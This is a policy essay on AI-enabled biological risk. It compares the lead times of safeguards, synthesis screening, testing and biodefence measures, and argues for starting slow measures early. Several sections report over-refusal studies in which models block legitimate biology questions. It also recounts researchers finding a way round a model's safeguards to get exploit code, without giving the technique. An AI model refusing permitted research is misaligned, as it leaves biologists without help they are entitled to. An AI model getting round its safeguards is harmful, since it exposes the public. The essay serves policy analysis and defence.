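The lead time of a measure is the time from deciding on it to having it work. Suppose a measure has a lead time of *L* years, the first model with a dangerous capability will arrive in *T* years, and the capability will be widely available without safeguards *A* years after that (the access lag). If work on the measure starts today, the public will be unprotected for

L − T − A

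years, or not at all if the result is negative. Now suppose the government waits for proof, which comes *D* years after the first model arrives. The unprotected period becomes

D + L − A.

The formula no longer includes *T* because a government that waits for proof makes no use of the time before the capability arrives. Its unprotected period is equally long whether the capability arrives next year or in twenty years.

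Waiting for proof guarantees an unprotected period whenever safeguards take longer to put in place than the time left between proof and wide access. That time is the access lag (A) minus the time proof takes (D). Recent estimates of the access lag range from three to ten months for general ability and hacking. The Active Site trial took almost eight months from its first session to its published results. If proof takes that long, at most about two months remain. By most of the estimates, the capability would already be widely available, and even a safeguard that worked immediately would come too late.

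### A worked example

Suppose a measure takes three years to build, the capability arrives in one year, the access lag is four months, and researchers need six months after the capability arrives to show that it exists.

| | Start now | Start after proof |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts | Today | In 1.5 years |
| Capability becomes widely available | In about 1.3 years | In about 1.3 years |
| Measure starts to work | In 3 years | In 4.5 years |
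| Unprotected period | About 1.7 years | About 3.2 years |

Even an immediate start is too late to avoid the unprotected period, but it makes the period 1.5 years shorter.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the 2025 survey of biosecurity experts, offers a rough way to value that difference. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and 0.4% if model safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA and RNA orders were also in place. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points a year would avert 1,275 expected deaths over 1.5 years. If the capability has only a 20% chance of arriving on this schedule, and starting early gains nothing otherwise, the figure is 255.

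An expected number of deaths is an average over possible outcomes. Starting early will most likely prevent no epidemic, since the measure has only about a 1.3% chance of preventing one even if the capability arrives.

The figure of 1,275 expected deaths is a minimum in one respect, because it assumes an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the smallest the survey counted. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths. With that average, the same calculation gives roughly 18,000 expected deaths, or 3,600 at a 20% chance.

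Other assumptions make the estimate too high. It assumes that half of non-experts could make influenza, which is far more than any trial has shown. The 0.85 points also depend on both measures working, and screening alone would probably achieve less.

### When waiting wins

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The last column gives the expected deaths that starting now would avoid if the capability arrives.

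| Assumptions | Unprotected if work starts now | Unprotected if work starts after proof | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.7 years | 3.2 years | 1,275 |
| Proof is immediate | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 850 |
| Capability arrives in five years | None | 3.2 years | About 2,700 |
| Measure takes three months, access lag is ten months | None | None | 0 |
| Measure reduces annual risk by only 0.2 points | 1.7 years | 3.2 years | 300 |

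If a measure is quick to put in place and the access lag is long, a government loses nothing by waiting. It should not rush the measure, because it can use the time to learn what the danger is.

If the capability is five years away, a government could wait two years and four months before starting work and still finish in time. It would then know more about the models and might design a better measure. A distant capability is therefore a good reason to delay the work, but not to delay it until the capability arrives.

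The 0.2-point case uses a more sceptical forecast. People who had seen the Active Site results put the annual risk of a major outbreak at 0.2%. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the risk. A measure that removed the whole increase would avoid about 300 expected deaths, or 60 at a 20% chance. These figures may still be too high, because the forecasters also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage but fewer than 100,000 deaths.

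Starting early can also do more harm than good. Suppose an early restriction on research delays a new treatment and causes 500 deaths, whether or not the dangerous capability ever arrives. At a 20% chance of arrival, the restriction would prevent 255 deaths on average, fewer than it causes. It would save lives overall only if the chance were above 39%. If a restriction written today also had a 50% chance of addressing the wrong danger and preventing no deaths, that threshold would rise to 78%.

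A measure that costs only money is much easier to justify. At an assumed value of $10 million per life, avoiding 255 expected deaths is worth about $2.6 billion. Even a tenth of that would justify spending on a great deal of planning, testing and legal drafting. The argument for starting early is therefore strong for measures that take a long time to put in place and burden few people, but much weaker for broad restrictions on biology.

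### The evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with most new technologies. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* says that governments cannot always wait for perfect evidence, but that acting on too little also has risks. Collingridge was mainly concerned with how hard a technology becomes to change, whereas the evidence dilemma emphasises that AI improves faster than researchers can study it. Officials also cannot count on knowing how long they have. The law firm Wiggin quotes the report's view that by 2030 AI progress could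 plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

The six months allowed for proof in the worked example may be too short. Even a partial explanation of the Active Site result came nine months after the result.

The absence of a catastrophic attack so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of three years without an attack is 99.1% at the lower risk and 95.6% at the higher one. After three such years, they should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 49%, and after ten, to 47%. At an annual risk of 1.5%, it would take about 46 years for an attack to become more likely than not. Most of the years without an attack also came before models had much biological skill.

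This reasoning has a limit, since years without an attack are equally compatible with there being no danger. The case for acting has to rest on positive evidence, such as test results, trials and attempts at misuse. Attempts may be more informative than catastrophes because they are more frequent. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users concealed their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Such cases show that people want this kind of help, but not that they meant to harm anyone or that the help would have worked.

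Irreversible harm is another reason to act early. Nobody can bring back the victims of an epidemic or recall a model's published weights, and a contagious agent keeps spreading after its release without further effort from the attacker. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule, though this can be hard once agencies, contracts and businesses depend on it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. In biosecurity, that favours measures that also help against natural epidemics, and rules that expire unless legislators renew them.

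### Mythos and Fable in 2026

SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* uses a recent cybersecurity case to argue for early planning. In April 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave it to people who defend important software instead of releasing it generally (Fortune, 2026). It named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and offered access to more than 40 other organisations (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

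Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Defenders could now find flaws faster than they could check them, report them and repair the software. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected. Then Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

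On 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Accounts of the deadline differ. SecureBio writes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to exclude foreign nationals. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials set the 90-minute deadline in a phone call at 1 p.m., when they told the company to take the models down but gave no details of the threat. The Decoder counts the 90 minutes from the written order, which arrived at about 5.20 p.m. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Reuters, describes around 24 hours of discussions involving several senior officials. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive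 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the order at 5.21 p.m. and does not mention a 90-minute deadline. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request, thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

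The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes the order as the government's most significant intervention yet in an AI company's operations. The order raised doubts about whether export controls can lawfully govern access to a model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) says the episode highlighted the lack of a consistent regulatory framework. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, though it objected to this becoming normal practice.

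These reports support SecureBio's main point. Defenders got early access because one company chose to give it, and officials restricted the public model without an established procedure. Some preparation had taken place, however. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AISI and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days before the restriction.

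The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic now proposes to score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. If this scale had existed in May, the company and the government might still have disagreed, but they could have argued about a score instead of whether there was a threat at all.

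The case also shows that some measures need very little lead time. The government and Anthropic removed a hosted model from public use in about nine hours, even counting from the 1 p.m. call, but deciding what to do next took 18 days. For access to hosted models, the preparation that matters is therefore a procedure for making such decisions. If the model had been open-weight, they could not have shut off access to it.

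### How far does a cyber case carry over to biology?

Defenders had nine weeks between the announcement of Project Glasswing and Fable's release. In that time a software company can fix many flaws and send the fixes to users over the internet. Nine weeks of early access to a model with dangerous biological skills would help less, because vaccines would still need trials and factories. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, point out that the physical infrastructure for biological defence improves more slowly than computing. Anthropic expected even software defence to take years. Planning for biological misuse therefore needs to start earlier than it did for cybersecurity.

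The moment to act would also be harder to recognise, because testers cannot watch a biological attack succeed as they can a cyberattack. SecureBio expects dangerous biological capability to emerge gradually, as models give people more and more help with work they must still do by hand. A reader of its article asked how anyone would show that a higher score on SecureBio's index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. This is a fair question after the Active Site trial, and officials would have to answer it under much greater pressure than researchers do.

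The need for physical work gives defenders some time. A hacker can use a leaked cyber capability the same evening, while someone with a biological plan may need months for materials and experiments. During those months, a developer might withdraw the model or a supplier might notice a suspicious order. SecureBio believes improvising would be far more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity. The possible harm is far greater, but an official with months to respond is less likely to need a 90-minute deadline.

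SecureBio also expects biological capability to follow the same path as cyber capability. OpenAI's ratings have so far risen much faster in cybersecurity than in biology, which gives little support for this. SecureBio makes biology tests, so it has a professional interest in more testing. The 2026 case is good evidence that governments lacked a procedure, but it does little to show when they will need one for biology.

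### The case for waiting and the case for resilience

The simplest objection to early action is that the evidence does not yet justify it. Sceptics can cite the poor record of past warnings and the result of the Active Site trial. They can also argue that early rules target the wrong danger. A rule written in 2023 might have targeted chatbots that list pathogens, but by 2026 researchers were more concerned about agents that operate design software and help troubleshoot experiments.

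Acting on thin evidence also has drawbacks, as the Fable order shows. Anthropic objected that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release new models. A similar order about biology would cut off medical researchers along with everyone else. SecureBio sees the episode as a failure to prepare, while sceptics could say it showed more fear than the evidence justified, and both descriptions fit the facts.

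Other critics accept the danger but would respond to it differently. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments cannot keep a dangerous capability from spreading indefinitely. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to control AI models indefinitely would similarly become more invasive and less effective every year.

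Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Society could, for example, improve disease monitoring or build the capacity to make vaccines quickly, though Toner is not a biosecurity expert and offers these only as illustrations. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or forecasting it earlier.

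In the formulas above, a delay increases *A*, the access lag. In the worked example, an extra year of lag would shorten the unprotected period to about 0.7 years if work starts immediately and 2.2 years if it starts after proof. A good forecast reduces *D*, and can make it negative, because work can then begin before the capability exists.

War on the Rocks criticises some biologists, including Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, for being too dismissive of the threat, although both have experience in synthetic virus design. But it also argues that AI cannot yet invent entirely new viruses and that attackers still need essential supplies. Defence should therefore rest mainly on being able to stop epidemics of known viruses, with a few measures specific to AI. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines preventing attacks with detection, attribution,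 response and recovery.

General resilience avoids much of the problem of speculative rules, because its value does not depend on a forecast about AI. Better disease monitoring would be useful against a natural epidemic even if models never gave novices any serious help. Monitoring networks and vaccine factories are also among the slowest measures to build, so people who prefer resilience have even more reason to start early. Toner and those who want tighter control of models disagree mainly about which measures to choose and how long controls should last.

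Resilience may also be too slow or too weak by itself. Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short, and is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years. A RAND strategy published in August combines nine measures because different attackers have to be stopped in different ways. RAND concludes that waiting for undeniable threats "will be waiting too long", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, told Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows exactly how fast the capability will advance, but that the time to build preventive infrastructure is now.

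### Commitments that take effect only when a test is met

A conditional, or "if-then", commitment lets a government or company plan early without imposing the full burden right away. It chooses a test and a response in advance, and the response takes effect only if a model meets the test. This gives sceptics a rule that depends on evidence, and gives supporters of early action a response that is worked out before it is needed.

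Developers' capability thresholds already work roughly like this. OpenAI applied its High safeguards in biology a month after warning that it expected to need them. It could respond quickly because much of the work was already done. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that the systems for detecting harmful use would have to be nearly perfect.

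A conditional commitment works less well for slow measures. Suppose a government had promised in early 2024 to start a three-year project once a model matched the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. GPT-4o would have met that condition about 11 months before o3 matched the top team. If the top team's score had marked the dangerous capability, and the access lag had been four months, the public would have been unprotected for about 21 months.

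Dividing the project into two parts would help. Suppose the first two of its three years cover design, testing and legal drafting, which burden almost nobody, and the last covers putting the rule into force. The government does the first part now and the second only if a model meets the test. If the capability arrives in four years, with 11 months' warning, the measure will take effect about three months before access becomes wide. If the capability never arrives, the government will have paid for the preparation but restricted no one. If it arrives in one year, the preparation will still be under way, and the result will be no better than in the original example.

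Choosing a test is difficult because the fastest tests are the least reliable. A written test gives results within days, but AI models' high scores in 2025 did not carry over to novices' work in the laboratory. A rule based on those scores would have restricted people because of a false alarm. Basing the rule on a laboratory trial would have avoided this, but a trial might detect a real capability only after it had spread. One response to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carried by the news agency AAP, welcomed "if-then" commitments but cautioned that quantitative benchmarks are still limited and the evidence has significant gaps.

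Someone must also have the authority to declare that a model has met the test. SecureBio leaves this to policymakers, along with the choice of response. If a developer declares it, the developer is judging its own product. An official would need a way to get access to the model and to confidential results before the release.

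## Which measures can start now, and how long do they take?

A developer can rewrite a safety classifier in about two months, but the European Union took more than four years to turn its proposed AI Act into duties for developers of general-purpose models. For both kinds of protection to be ready by the same date, work on legislation has to start years earlier. The measures also differ in how much they burden legitimate biologists, and in whether they would be worth having if models stopped improving.

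### Safeguards on models

Developers usually combine refusal training, classifiers and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) favours layering them because each is imperfect. Two layers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests would together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same requests.

Claude Fable 5 is a precedent for how long such safeguards take to refine and how they can disrupt users' work. When Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Silicon Canals reported that journalists saw Fable pass on questions about mRNA vaccines, basic cancer mechanisms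 and what mitochondria are. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling found that the classifier triggered almost as soon as a new programming session began.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a more precise classifier, after spending several weeks rewriting its rules, consulting experts and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The process took about two months from Fable's release, including nearly three weeks when the model was offline because of the government's order.

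The improvement mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Fable still hands over most questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* does not recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development. Users pay for a question that triggers the biology classifier even if Fable never begins to answer, and they pay extra for the weaker model's answer. Anthropic charges for blocked questions to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic also says biology is among the categories with the fewest wrongful blocks.

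Even an accurate classifier will block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones, because dangerous ones are rare. In a hypothetical example, ten in every million biology questions are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 10% of the rest. It blocks about 10,500 harmless questions for each dangerous one. Cutting wrongful blocks by 85% would lower that to about 1,600.

### How much legitimate biology do models refuse?

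*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, in 52 models. It used 398 prompts that a model should refuse from the general public and 144 that it should answer. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the hazardous prompts (96.4%) but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its wrongful refusals were concentrated in questions about risky subjects, so they probably affect virologists much more than other biologists.

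Stricter safeguards do not always make a model less helpful on harmless prompts. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of hazardous prompts to refusing 73.5%, while its answers to harmless prompts barely changed. But that is still well below Sonnet's 96.4%, and the hazardous prompts Gemini still doesn't refuse may be the hardest to distinguish from ordinary research.

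Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, argue that a model's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of how well it recognises danger. They wrote protein-design tasks in sets of three, changing only the target protein and how risky its source was. Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95% across 19 models. Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless tasks from its rate on the riskiest ones. A model that refuses 90% of the riskiest tasks and 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.10, while one that refuses 85% and 10% scores 0.75. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions because it refused more harmless tasks without refusing more risky ones.

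This score is also hard to interpret because even the riskiest tasks in the main test were framed as legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, and it is debatable whether a model should refuse them. Results for a single model can also differ widely between tests. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the *RefusalBench* prompts but fewer than 30% of the hazardous ones in *BioTIER*. The two tests used different types of question, instructions to the model, services to reach it and scoring rules, and any of these might explain the gap.

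Real research often involves data files and many steps. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks based on published studies and 46 invented tasks with a hazard hidden in the data. Depending on the model and the software running it, agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Most combinations of model and software refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had examined the data. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%.

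The test's design exaggerates this failure. The routine tasks were full of words likely to trigger a filter, and the authors kept such words out of the hazardous ones. Half of the authors work for American Wetware or LatchBio, biotechnology companies that could benefit from fewer refusals. Still, the results show that filters can react to vocabulary and miss a biological hazard. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether each task was safe, some agents found hazards they had previously missed, but too few requests got past the filters to measure the improvement.

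When an AI provider blocks legitimate requests, a university or hospital cannot fix the problem by adding a more precise filter of its own, because the provider has already blocked the request. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) found that Anthropic's systems refused about a third of legitimate biology questions sent to Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. Mahato did not test whether these refusals made anyone safer.

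Stricter refusals by one developer also achieve little if another model answers the same questions. The most permissive model in *BioTIER* answered about 95% of the hazardous prompts. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so a stricter developer may still be withholding better help than the permissive model can give.

### Verified access

Verified access could ease the burden of safeguards on biologists without giving everyone the same abilities. A developer checks a researcher's identity and institution, then loosens the safeguards on that account. The Frontier Model Forum still classed identity checks as experimental in July 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, which offers its life-science models to trusted developers working on biological defence, according to the company's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026).

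Anthropic's programme took longer to reach ordinary researchers. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that most biologists and chemists would remain limited to its Opus models while the company set up an access programme with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Researchers therefore waited about five months after the release of Mythos 5, and probably longer if their applications took time.

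SecureBio wants a national standard under which unverified users would not get advanced biological capabilities by default. This would replace a patchwork of company decisions, but it could exclude capable people at small companies or institutions that the verifier does not recognise. Chan and colleagues also point out that insiders with bad intentions can get past verification and monitoring because they already have authorisation.

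Developers can easily relax safeguards on hosted models if forecasts of danger prove too high, as Anthropic did in August. If progress is fast, these safeguards protect the public only until an equally capable open-weight model appears. They can therefore gain time, but they are a poor substitute for slower measures.

### Capacity to test models

Officials and developers need reliable tests to know when to tighten or relax safeguards. SecureBio notes that access for outside testers varies between developers, that developers often decide what testers may examine, and that nothing requires developers to act on the findings. It proposes that the US government require independent biology tests of any model the government buys or deploys. Under the proposal, developers that submit models for testing and fix the problems would get some protection from legal liability.

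That protection would give companies a reason to cooperate, but it might also shield a company whose model had passed a weak test. The protection's value depends on who chooses the test. Virginia has passed a law ordering a study of a related idea, in which developers could voluntarily submit models to independent experts and receive a seal of approval.

Such a seal could soon be out of date. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models after a few weeks, one refused 28 percentage points more of the hazardous prompts than before, two refused 15 and 12 points fewer, and only Claude Opus 4.8 was stable. A seal issued in May would have been misleading for three of the four models by July, so testers need continuing access.

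Evaluators also need versions of models without safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators withheld their private tests because Anthropic would retain the prompts for 30 days. If a test leaks, developers might train on it, which would make its results unreliable.

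An existing written test takes days to run, but the Active Site trial took more than a year and cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That trial could easily have missed a rise in success from 6.6% to 12.3%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that rise would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group, which would cost about $7.4 million to $9.9 million at the same rate per person.

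A permanent team could report sooner because it could recruit participants, register its design and prepare the laboratory before a developer releases a model, leaving only the eight weeks of bench work and the analysis. Repeating the same trial would also show whether successive models help people more, which can't be judged from single trials with different tasks. The money would still be well spent if progress turned out to be slow, since a well-designed trial that found little uplift would be a good reason to remove restrictions on biologists.

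### Checks on DNA and RNA orders

Synthesis screening happens before a digital design is made into a physical molecule. A supplier compares each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous agents and checks who the customer is. These checks apply whether the customer used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Respondents to the 2025 survey of biosecurity experts expected mandatory screening and model safeguards together to remove most of the risk that AI would add.

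Chan and colleagues warn that many screening systems look for similarity to known hazards, while AI design tools can produce working sequences that look quite different. Screening therefore needs regular updates, and probably also software that predicts what a sequence does. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, which rules covering only mail-order suppliers would miss.

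US policy shows how slowly such checks can be introduced. In October 2023, President Biden ordered officials to create a screening framework. They published it in April 2024, and from 26 April 2025, about 18 months after the order, it was due to apply to purchases made with federal research funding. Nine days after it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The framework was a condition of federal funding, so it did not cover buyers who used only private money. Covering everyone would require a law, and members of Congress have proposed bills to do this.

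The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place legal duties on suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA. If the proposal moved as fast as the AI Act, those duties would apply in about March 2030. The AI Act was unusually broad, so a narrower law might pass sooner.

Screening costs suppliers money and can delay orders that need a manual check. Under voluntary rules, a supplier that skips the checks can be cheaper and faster than one that does them. A legal duty to screen is therefore fairer to suppliers, as well as harder for customers to avoid. Its benefit does not depend much on forecasts about AI, but it will not stop an attacker who can get material elsewhere.

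### Detecting and surviving an outbreak

Public defences limit the damage if the other measures fail to prevent an attack. They also work against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

OpenAI's June 2026 biodefence plan has five parts: giving defenders access to its models, speeding up medical countermeasures, building early-warning systems, improving diagnosis and response, and measuring whether any of this works. The early-warning part includes metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect an agent nobody was looking for. The plan also covers clean-air technology and better respiratory protection. It contains no budget or deadlines, so it is hard to judge how much OpenAI will contribute.

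Earlier warning is valuable because infections can grow exponentially. If the number of cases doubles every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner means one-eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. An emergency can speed up work on detection systems. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national wastewater monitoring system in September 2020, about eight months after the country's first confirmed COVID-19 case, but by then the virus had spread widely. A system that looks for unknown agents is harder to build than one that tracks a known virus.

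Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome appearing online in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Almost all of that time went on testing, manufacturing and review, so even instant design would have saved only a few days. In its plan, OpenAI recognises this constraint and asks governments to fund testing facilities and expand manufacturing. Building factories and trial networks before an outbreak would probably save more time than a better model, though models might help researchers avoid candidates likely to fail.

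Protective equipment is one of the few defences a government can simply buy. If reusable respirators cost $30 each, supplying ten million essential workers would cost $300 million, plus storage, fitting and replacement filters. Buying in advance matters because every country wants the same equipment once an outbreak starts. Respirators do not need updating for each new virus, but they help little against agents that spread through food or water.

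### What the law requires

Current AI laws mostly require developers to assess severe risks, write down how they will manage them and report serious incidents. They do not set a level of biological capability at which a developer must stop.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as Marshall and colleagues note. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice must always assess the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance with the Act in another way. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's duties, but not from those for models with systemic risk.

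California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. These risks include expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

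New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so courts cannot enforce it.

These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety policy. They let the company decide how much uplift is too much, and none requires a laboratory trial with people. They regulate developers, so they don't directly affect DNA suppliers, disease monitoring or vaccine factories.

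### Lead times and usefulness compared

Each lead time below comes from a precedent above where one exists. The figures for respirators and permanent vaccine capacity are rough judgements.

| Measure | Lead time | If models improve slowly | If models improve quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| More precise classifiers | About two months | Reduce the burden on biologists | Protect hosted models until open-weight models catch up |
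| Verified access | About five months for Anthropic's programme | Gives researchers fuller use of models | Keeps advanced help from most unverified users of hosted models |
| Written tests of models | Days for an existing test | Show that restrictions can be relaxed | Give the earliest warning, but do not measure success in the laboratory |
| Laboratory trials with people | More than a year at first, probably less for repeats | Provide the best evidence of low uplift | May report too late unless a team is already in place |
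| Synthesis screening as a funding condition | About 18 months in the US | Still stops some attackers who do not use AI | Covers users of open-weight models, but needs frequent updates |
| Synthesis screening by law | Perhaps four years in the EU | As above, with fewer gaps | Very useful, but likely to arrive late unless work starts now |
| Stockpile of respirators | Probably months, if bought before an outbreak | Useful in natural epidemics of airborne disease | Useful against airborne agents, including new ones |
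| Wastewater monitoring | About eight months in the US during an emergency | Useful for tracking ordinary disease | Gives earlier warning if it can detect unfamiliar agents |
| Vaccine for a new disease | About 11 months for COVID-19 | Needed for natural epidemics | Too slow to stop the first wave |
| Permanent vaccine testing and manufacturing capacity | Probably several years | Useful in natural epidemics | Shortens the slowest part of the response |
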